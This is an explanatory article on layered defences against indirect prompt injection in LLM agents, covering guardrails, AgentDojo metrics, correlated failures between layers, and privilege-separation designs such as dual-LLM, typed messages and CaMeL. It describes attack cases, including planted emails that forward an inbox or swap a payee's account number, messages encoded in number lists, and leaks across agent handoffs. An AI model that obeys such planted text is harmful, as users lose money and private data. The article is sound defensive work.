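# Runtime guardrails, parser functions and audit trails as layered defences for LLM agents

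## How planted text takes over an agent, and where defences sit

An LLM agent is a program that connects a large language model (LLM) to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service, and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. Much of what the agent reads comes from people its user has never met, and any of them can plant text that changes what it does. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions or false data in content that an agent will read while doing a legitimate task.

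A runtime guardrail is a check outside the model that screens text or tool calls while the agent runs, and can block or change them. A parser function extracts the data a task needs from untrusted content and withholds the rest. An audit trail records the agent's inputs, tool calls and policy decisions for later review. None of these defences stops every attack, so builders combine several in a fixed order to form a defence stack around one agent.

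### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a plumber has emailed. The agent works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request.
2. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to give it. Here it searches the inbox for the plumber's name.
3. The program executes the call.
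4. The tool returns a result, in this case the full text of the email. The program adds it to the context, the running text that the model reads before each decision.
5. The model reads the context again and decides what comes next. It may call the payment tool with an account number and a sum or, once the payment has gone through, write a closing answer to the user.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop slightly differently, with optional steps for database lookups and for reasoning before a call. The survey locates the vulnerability in the agent's context, which holds both the trusted request and the untrusted tool result with only textual separators between them, whereas an ordinary program has separate channels for different kinds of input.

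Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put the same point in symbols. Write T for the user's task, M for the model, Cᵢ for the i-th tool call and Oᵢ for the result it returns. The next call is then

Cₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ)).

An attacker who controls part of one result can replace Oₜ with O′ₜ without access to the task, the model or the tools. O′ₜ goes into M alongside T and stays in the context for every later call, so one poisoned email can still affect a decision several steps later.

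*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why a model would follow instructions in an email by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field, and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark off the email with delimiters or train the model to prioritise its developer's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but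 they don't create a boundary that software enforces.

For this reason David C thinks that prompt injection may never go away as completely as SQL injection can. The article describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them.

### Two versions of the invoice attack

In version A, the email contains a request to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, this is action hijacking, because the agent calls a tool it doesn't need for paying the invoice.

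Version B is an example of parameter hijacking. The email looks like an ordinary invoice, but the account number belongs to a thief. The agent calls the payment tool as the user wanted, with only the account number wrong.

The confusion of instructions with data explains version A well but version B only in part. A model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from data would ignore the request to forward the inbox. It would still pay the thief, because the account number really is data, and the task calls for an account number. A human bookkeeper could make the same mistake. Comparing the account number with something outside the email, such as the account the plumber used last year, would expose version B.

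Definitions of indirect prompt injection differ. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, ties the term to planted instructions. OWASP's *Input threats* has a separate heading, "agent message structure manipulation", for cases such as a validly formatted tool response with an altered recipient. The broader definition, which covers both, is more useful for judging defences, since both attacks arrive through the same email and the user loses money either way.

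### Where each defence sits on the loop

A text screen checks what comes back in step 4 and blocks or cleans anything that looks like an attack before the model reads it. A parser function also acts at step 4, but it passes on only specific fields, such as a payee, a sum and an account number, instead of the whole email. A tool-call check restricts which tools the agent has, or judges each proposed call between steps 2 and 3 and can refuse it. An audit trail records all the steps, but it can help prevent harm only if a person or program acts on the record.

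In the notation above, the first two are a function P that the program applies to each raw result, so the model reads P(Oₜ) instead of Oₜ. The next component has to deal with whatever P lets through. A handoff is the point at which one defence passes its output to the next defence, the agent or a tool. Builders can also change M by training the model to resist planted instructions. Wang and colleagues class this as a model-level defence, between defences that work on text and those that work on execution.

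A defence's position limits what it can detect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The invoice attacks are less confined, because the thief's account number appears in the email, the parsed data and the payment call. Three defences could therefore detect it, but each needs a trustworthy number to compare it with.

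### AgentDojo, a benchmark for attack and defence

To compare defences, researchers need many tasks, many attacks and a reliable way of judging both. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set of simulated applications for this purpose. The benchmark has four domains, and each pairs every user task with every attacker goal:

| Domain | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
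|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, similar to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The benchmark puts the planted text where an outsider could realistically write, and only in content that the agent has to read to do its job. Otherwise an agent might look safe merely because it never opened the poisoned message.

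Two separate functions check each attacked run. A utility function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, using its answer and the state of the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run. A security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. This separation matters in version A, where an agent can pay the plumber correctly and forward the inbox in the same run; a test that checked only the payment would record a success. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code instead of an LLM as judge because an injection that could hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

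Researchers have continued to use and expand AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four of its domains, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of user task and attacker goal in the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies in full. Real agents often have to work out what to do from what they find, for example from a configuration file or a condition that depends on the data. A defence that discards most incoming content loses little on the first kind of task but may fail on the second, so its benchmark utility score can overstate how useful it is. AgentDojo also contains fewer cases of version B than of version A. The tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the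 attack in only 17% of cases. In the other 83%, the attacker needs another tool, and a tool-call check could catch its use.

### What the scores measure

Four measures recur in this field. In the invoice example they work out as follows.

| Measure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs | The agent forwards the inbox (A) or pays the thief (B) |
| Benign utility | Unattacked runs | The agent pays the plumber the right sum |
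| Utility under attack | Attacked runs | The agent still pays the plumber the right sum |
| False positive rate | Harmless items that a defence examines | The defence flags a genuine invoice as an attack |

For utility under attack, Debenedetti and colleagues add the condition that the run must leave no harmful side effects.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent does its job, because an agent that does nothing scores a perfect 0%. In the original AgentDojo tests, Cohere's Command-R+ had an attack success rate of about 1%, against 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Command-R+ also completed only 25% of the user tasks when nobody was attacking, against 69% for GPT-4o. It was no better defended than GPT-4o, but often lacked the ability to carry out either the user's task or the attacker's. Those models are long out of date, but any new defence that makes an agent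 clumsier can lower its attack success rate in the same way. A capable model need not be as exposed as GPT-4o, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed 67% of the user tasks without an attack and had an attack success rate of 11%.

Yu and colleagues define risk as the attack success rate divided by utility under attack. A risk of 3% means three successful attacks for every hundred tasks the agent completes. The ratio is useful for comparing two defences on the same model, but it can still favour an agent that completes few tasks. On the 2024 figures, Command-R+ has about 4 successful attacks per hundred completed tasks and GPT-4o has about 95, so Command-R+ looks far better even though it fails three tasks in four. For an agent that does nothing, the ratio is zero divided by zero. It is safer to read the two rates side by side.

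False positives also disrupt more tasks than their rate suggests, because an agent reads many items during one task. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and stops the agent each time. If a task involves reading 20 messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf injection detector that aborted the run at any alarm, and utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%. Some of that fall comes from correct alarms, since aborting also ends the user's task, but they found that the detector raised too many false ones.

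GPT-4o's 48% attack success rate is also an average of very uneven results, including 92% in the Slack domain, where attackers controlled a large part of what the tools returned, and 0% for one travel attack that required two unrelated actions. The figure comes from a fixed attack, written in advance without regard to any particular defence. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on how the defence works or responds, is a harder test.

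### Why OWASP and the NCSC recommend layers

Both bodies assume that some injections will get through. OWASP lists seven layers of protection against prompt injection, names a flaw in each, and concludes that no layer is enough alone and that the typical best practice is to combine them all. The first layer is the model's training and instructions, which attackers can still get around. The second is filtering and detecting suspicious text, but new attacks keep evading this layer, and it also raises false alarms.

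The other five layers limit the damage once an injection has succeeded. One is human approval of selected actions, which OWASP calls a strong defence when used in moderation; people who must approve a long run of harmless actions soon stop checking them. Another is automated oversight, which might stop an email summariser that tries to send a thousand emails, though only after the behaviour has begun. The last three progressively narrow the agent's permissions, first to those of its user, then to those its task requires, and finally to those the current step requires. Narrowing is difficult because a task's requirements are not always known in advance.

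In the invoice example, an agent without permission to send email cannot forward the inbox, even if version A leads it to try. Narrowing permissions cannot stop version B, because the task requires the agent to be able to pay. Of the five damage-limiting layers, human approval seems the most likely to catch version B, but only if the person checks the account number instead of approving the payment on the plumber's name alone.

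Writing for the NCSC, David C reaches a similar position because the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. If this flaw can't be fixed at the root, an organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. The article therefore recommends four things: developers who know about the problem, a design that constrains what the system can do, techniques that make injection harder, and monitoring. It puts most weight on design, especially deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rules every time, whatever the text says. It warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection outright. Monitoring helps because attackers usually need several tries, and failed tool calls can expose them early.

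David C also recommends that an LLM processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This rule would stop both versions of the attack, but applied strictly it would also block the task, since a plumber has no right to move money out of the customer's account. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

Advice from 2026 takes the same approach. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition of its Top 10 list of LLM risks, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what agents can access, decide and do. Prompt injection is first on the list for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are relatively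 few. Its rank therefore reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of harm. The NCSC issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, with formal guidance to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice calls for sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that it also calls for logging, auditing and a means of shutting an agent down at once.

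OWASP and the NCSC argue for layered defences on the grounds that each single defence is weak. That is a good reason to distrust any one layer, but it doesn't establish how much a second layer adds, because an email that gets past the first may get past the second for the same reason.

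## When adding layers multiplies protection, and when it does not

The case for stacking rests on a rule of probability. Call the share of attacks that a layer lets through its miss rate. For two layers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the layers miss attacks independently, an attack that gets past the first layer is as likely as any other to get past the second. The miss rates then multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1%, and three let through 0.1%.

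If the layers' failures are not independent, the share of attacks that gets past all of them can be as high as the best layer's own miss rate. This happens when every attack that gets past the best layer also gets past the others, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks still miss 10% together. The combined miss rate can also be lower than the product of the individual rates, and it is zero if every attack that gets past one layer is caught by another.

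A small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, one attack in twenty defeats all three, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, and all three together miss only about 0.015% of those. The stack lets through 5.01% of all attacks, about fifty times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the three miss rates. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change that figure. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines as the chance that a common cause makes the other channels fail too. Here it is one half, because half of each layer's misses come from the shared weakness.

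Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact result for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ is zero if the layers are independent and one if they miss exactly the same attacks. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%. The second layer is still worth having because it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.7%, but an independent layer would cut it to 1%. The formula also requires both layers to check the same input. A parser may rewrite an email before the next check runs, so testing each layer separately on the original email doesn't establish how the stack will behave.

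### Repeated attempts and false alarms

Even a low miss rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A stack that lets through 0.4% of attacks has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 500 tries. Correlation between layers also affects how many tries an attacker needs. An even chance of success takes 693 tries against the 0.1% stack, but only 14 against the 5% stack.

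Real attempts are not fully independent. Sending the same email again gains nothing if a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. But attackers can also learn from their failures, and *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) points out that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how soon the first success will come.

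Adding layers also increases false alarms over a long task. If each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless tool calls, one layer interrupts about a third of tasks that take 40 calls. Three layers make 120 checks per task and, if their errors are independent, interrupt 70% of tasks. To interrupt only 5%, each layer would need a false positive rate of about 0.04%.

Correlation between layers has the opposite effect on false alarms. If all three layers stopped the same harmless calls, together they would interrupt no more tasks than one layer does. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that adding a layer unlike the others interrupts more harmless tasks than adding a similar one. In the stack they assembled, however, interactions between layers cancelled the benefit of overlapping false alarms.

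A builder could compromise by stopping a call only when at least two of the three layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, this would cut interrupted tasks from 70% to about 1% but raise missed attacks from 0.1% to 2.8%.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption forty years ago, in a setting without attackers. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the majority result becomes the output. The method should be very reliable if separately written programs fail independently.

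Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, collected 27 versions of one program from students at two American universities. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

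The 27 versions were individually very reliable, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

A shared teacher cannot explain this, because the common faults Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some of these faults came from a shared misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

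The result was long disputed. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students blamed casual classroom methods. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA studies had never tested for statistical independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used a process close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. A better process might still weaken the correlation between failures, but nobody had shown that with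 a controlled experiment.

The reply also reports that voting groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%. Diversity therefore helped considerably, but much less than multiplying failure rates would suggest. It is uncertain how far this applies to other software, because Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and said the result might not extend to others.

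Testing can show dependence between layers more easily than independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software requires. Agent builders have more modest targets but face a similar difficulty. To be 95% confident that a stack misses no more than 0.1% of attacks, a tester would need to run about 3,000 attacks without a single success, nearly five times the 629 attacked cases in the original AgentDojo.

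### Shared difficulty

Littlewood and Strigini apply the lessons of this research to security. Write θ_A(x) for the chance that defence A misses a particular attack x, and Q_A for the average of that chance over all the attacks that arrive. For two defences,

P(A and B both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and two text screens each miss 1% of the crude ones and 19% of the subtle ones. Each screen then misses 10% of attacks on average. Even if the screens are independent on any given attack, they jointly miss (0.01² + 0.19²)/2, or 1.8%, instead of the 1% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

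If B is instead strong on the subtle attacks and weak on the crude ones, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, of attacks. This is about a fifth of the miss rate under independence, so designers can aim for better than independence. The two highest-ranked defences may therefore not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in, and recommend measuring miss rates for each type of attack as well as the average.

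Designers can make defences differ in three ways. They can keep each layer's team and machines apart (separation), which could at best make the layers' failures independent. They can require different methods for the same job (forced diversity). Or they can make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others (tailored diversity), which requires knowing what each layer misses.

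Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply even to deliberate attacks, though some security engineers disagree. They reason that the defender still doesn't know what will arrive or when, and that judging a system "sufficiently secure" already involves a judgement about likelihood. This seems right, but in practice the averages depend on the mix of attacks, and an attacker who finds out what gets past both layers can send only that.

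### What agent defences have in common

Chu gives the usual advice to use "multiple independent controls at different layers", so that each covers the others' failures. But controls that are independent in the everyday sense, with different makers and separate code, can still miss the same attacks. This can happen with agent defences for at least three reasons.

One reason layers can fail together is that many of them are language models, which make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Adding a second judge model from another vendor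 may therefore help less than expected, especially if both models are accurate. This evidence is indirect, because a guardrail that only blocks or allows can be wrong about an attack in just one way, so two that are both wrong always agree. The protection they add together depends on how often both are wrong about the same item.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data and similar tuning as causes. These figures probably overstate how strongly guardrails' errors correlate, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong at once.

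Defences may also be trained on the same attacks. If two vendors train their detectors on the same public collection of injections, any kind of attack missing from it is new to both detectors, so combining them doesn't make up for the omission.

Finally, the layers may all read the same text. If a text screen, the agent and an LLM judge each read the plumber's email, wording that misleads one may also mislead the others.

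### Defences that differ in kind

A check that doesn't interpret the attacker's prose removes this last common cause. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a four-layer design for healthcare agents. One layer labels untrusted content and relies on the model to treat it accordingly, and the paper calls this the most brittle of the four. The others isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, keep passwords in a separate program (a credential proxy), and restrict which network addresses the agent can contact. If an email tricks the model into trying to send data to a thief, the network rule still blocks the thief's address, regardless of the email's wording.

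Yang offers some direct support for combining different kinds of checks. A set of fixed rules and an LLM judge together missed about as few harmful actions as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts, while two LLM judges missed nearly five times as many as predicted. However, a different kind of check can still perform poorly, and it may miss the same actions the others miss.

In version A of the invoice attack, where the email tells the agent to forward the inbox, a text screen might miss the request, but a network rule could still block the outside address. In version B, where the invoice carries the thief's account number, the invoice text and the connection to the bank both look ordinary. Suppose that 90% of attacks are like A and 10% like B, that the screen misses 10% of A and 60% of B, and that the network rule misses 1% of A and all of B. Multiplying the layers' average miss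 rates, 15% and 10.9%, gives 1.6%, but 6.1% of attacks actually get past both layers, almost all of them version B.

Checking the account number against last year's would help with version B. The check ignores the email's wording, so it fails for other reasons, such as when the plumber is new or has changed banks. But last year's number must come from a record the email's sender cannot alter. If the agent updates its payee list from incoming invoices, one poisoned email can corrupt both the payment and the record used to check it.

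## What typed parsers and separated agents guarantee by design

Every defence compared so far lets some attacks through, and the harm then depends on what the model reading the planted text can do. Privilege separation limits that harm by splitting the agent in two. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no dangerous tools, while a privileged model chooses the actions and never sees that text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to operating systems, where one privileged process keeps the sensitive powers and user-facing processes can reach them only through a narrow interface.

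Even if an injection takes full control of the quarantined model, that model has no tools to call. This protection comes from how ordinary software connects the two models, so it holds however persuasive the planted text is. Its value to the user depends on what passes from one model to the other.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic design. A third component, the controller, is a conventional program that runs the tools and carries values between the models. To pay the plumber's invoice, the system would work like this:

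1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the plumber's latest email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller does so and reports only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the account number and the sum in $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
5. The privileged model calls the payment tool with $VAR2 and $VAR3, and the controller fills in the real values as it executes the call.

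The privileged model can refer to these opaque variables by name and pass them to tools, but it can't read their contents. In Willison's example, the controller shows the user a summary of an email that the privileged model never sees.

The pattern fails when the next step depends on what the text says. If the plumber writes that the job isn't finished, the privileged model doesn't receive that information and pays anyway. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which the privileged half of a bug-fixing agent received nothing from the bug report. The agent fixed none of 232 bugs, while an undefended agent with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, fixed 61%.

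### Typed messages

Willison allowed one exception to the ban on passing text back. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. Type-directed privilege separation extends this exception to other kinds of value. Jacob and colleagues call the result a "handoff", but "typed message" avoids confusion with the handoffs between defences. It works in four steps:

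1. The designer decides which facts the privileged model needs and writes a form with a typed field for each.
2. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the form.
3. The model provider's structured-output feature forces the answers to fit the form.
4. The privileged model reads the completed form alongside the user's request and chooses an action.

Only four types may pass:

| Type | Permitted values | Possible use for an invoice |
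|---|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers | Days until payment is due |
| Float | Decimal numbers | The sum |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether the job is finished |
| Enum (fixed choice) | One item from a list the designer wrote in advance | One of the user's saved payees |

Jacob and colleagues bar free text because it could carry instructions. With the permitted types, an attacker can influence which value is passed on but cannot write a new one. A form may contain several fields or a list of values, but the designer must cap the length of lists. Otherwise an attacker could encode a message in a long list of numbers, one letter per number, and the privileged model might decode it.

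A single integer has the same problem, since a number with no upper limit can encode text of any length. Jacob and colleagues treat integers as safe because they are purely numeric. A model is unlikely to decode a huge number as text, but limiting every integer to a range is safer than relying on that.

### A review in seven bits

Their shopping agent looks for a product in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million items, and reads customer reviews before buying. Anyone can write a review, so the quarantined model reads each one and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.

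Each score has 11 possible values, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible messages. Each message can carry at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits, however long the review is. A designer could inspect all 121 messages and confirm that none contains an instruction.

The agent then takes the median of each score, which also limits the effect of a false score. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9, with a median of 8. If an attacker gets the 9 changed to 0, the median falls only to 7. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still set the median to any score they choose.

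The guarantee covers only text that goes through the quarantined model, which here means the reviews. The privileged model reads the rest of the product page directly, so on a marketplace where sellers write their own descriptions, those descriptions would also need to go through the quarantined model.

### Results from three agents

Jacob and colleagues also built a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, and compared all three with undefended versions.

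| Agent (model) | Test set | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, typed | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 500 requests | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 100 email exchanges | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 180 bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to extract private details from the user's calendar. Its typed message lists the times that person has suggested, each from a fixed set of slots. The privileged model compares these with the calendar and either books a slot or proposes others. A separate model, which never sees the other person's emails, writes the reply.

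Bug fixing needs a more detailed message. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code and sends the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious regions. Each region consists of a file number, first and last line numbers, and a role from a fixed list, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planning model receives this message and a clean copy of the code, but not the bug report. It explores the code and writes three plans in ordinary prose. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries out that plan.

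The typed version fixed about 81 of the 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended agent. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the prose in bug reports, which often contains explanations that a list of code regions cannot convey. The shopping and calendar agents had no measurable loss because their decisions depend on a few scores or times.

The tests in which no attack succeeded used fixed attacks, and each checked for one kind of harm, such as an unwanted file in the bug fix. The results show that the software enforced the separation in these runs, but the argument that it would also resist differently worded attacks rests on the design. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) also tested a two-agent split, on an open-source agent platform.

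### CaMeL: a fixed plan with labelled data

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, and Willison (2025) accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then does everything in the right order but sends the document to the wrong person. This is parameter hijacking, as in version B of the invoice attack.

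The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"). Its privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the plan might be:

```
email   = get_latest_email("plumber")
account = ask_quarantined("account number", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined("sum due", email)
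send_money(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its origin and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the system's name. Any value computed from another inherits its label, so if the email is untrusted, the account number and the sum taken from it are too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, an ordinary function that looks at the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the agent may always read the latest email, but it may send an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

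*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: only the user's request and other trusted information determine the possible sequences of tool calls. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a step. The second is that the policies apply to every call. Without policies, only control-flow integrity remains, and untrusted data can still put a thief's account number into a planned payment.

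*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about small formal models of such agents. In a dual-LLM agent, an injection cannot add calls. It can only make an answer wrong, but a wrong answer can still leak data. In one example, the quarantined model receives a user's private notes and an outsider's email, and is asked to draft a reply. An injection makes it quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends.

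CaMeL-style labels mark the draft as private because the notes went into it, so the system refuses to send it. Dongol proves that no messages then leave the agent, whatever the quarantined model does, which means the system blocks the honest reply too.

Labels can also miss a leak. If the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, both values are public, but which one it sends can reveal something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks influence through branches. Dongol's proofs cover information leaks, so they do not cover an injected payment that reveals nothing.

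### Several separated agents together

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent does not extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed both. The researchers planted text in the database, and the database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated it as data.

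The orchestrator's plan then inserted a summary of the database result into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats its instructions as trusted, so its plan included emailing the applicants' details to an outsider. Each of the three agents' own guarantees held, but the handoff caused untrusted data to be treated as a trusted request.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff separate channels for instructions and data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

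### The cost in completed tasks

Accounts of CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo differ widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67%, whereas Hu and colleagues cite about 35%. Model choice probably explains much of the gap, since Hu and colleagues were discussing runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their own test with that model and fewer retries, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate run, in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 unattacked tasks.

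Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any. It needs the exact format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add output formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates work to four specialist agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and by an average of about 27 points for three weaker models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by about another 3 points across all five models.

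### What the guarantees leave out

A typed parser still lets through a false value of a permitted type. Such a value can do as much harm as an injected instruction, but Jacob and colleagues exclude it from their definition of prompt injection, so their guarantee doesn't cover it. The number of bits in a message limits what an attacker can express, but not the damage. If a system releases a payment when an agent reports that a job is finished, one false "true" is enough to release it.

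An attacker can also use false values to misdirect a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans include routine branches, such as dismissing a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to an attacker's website, even though every step was in the plan. Policies help little, because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

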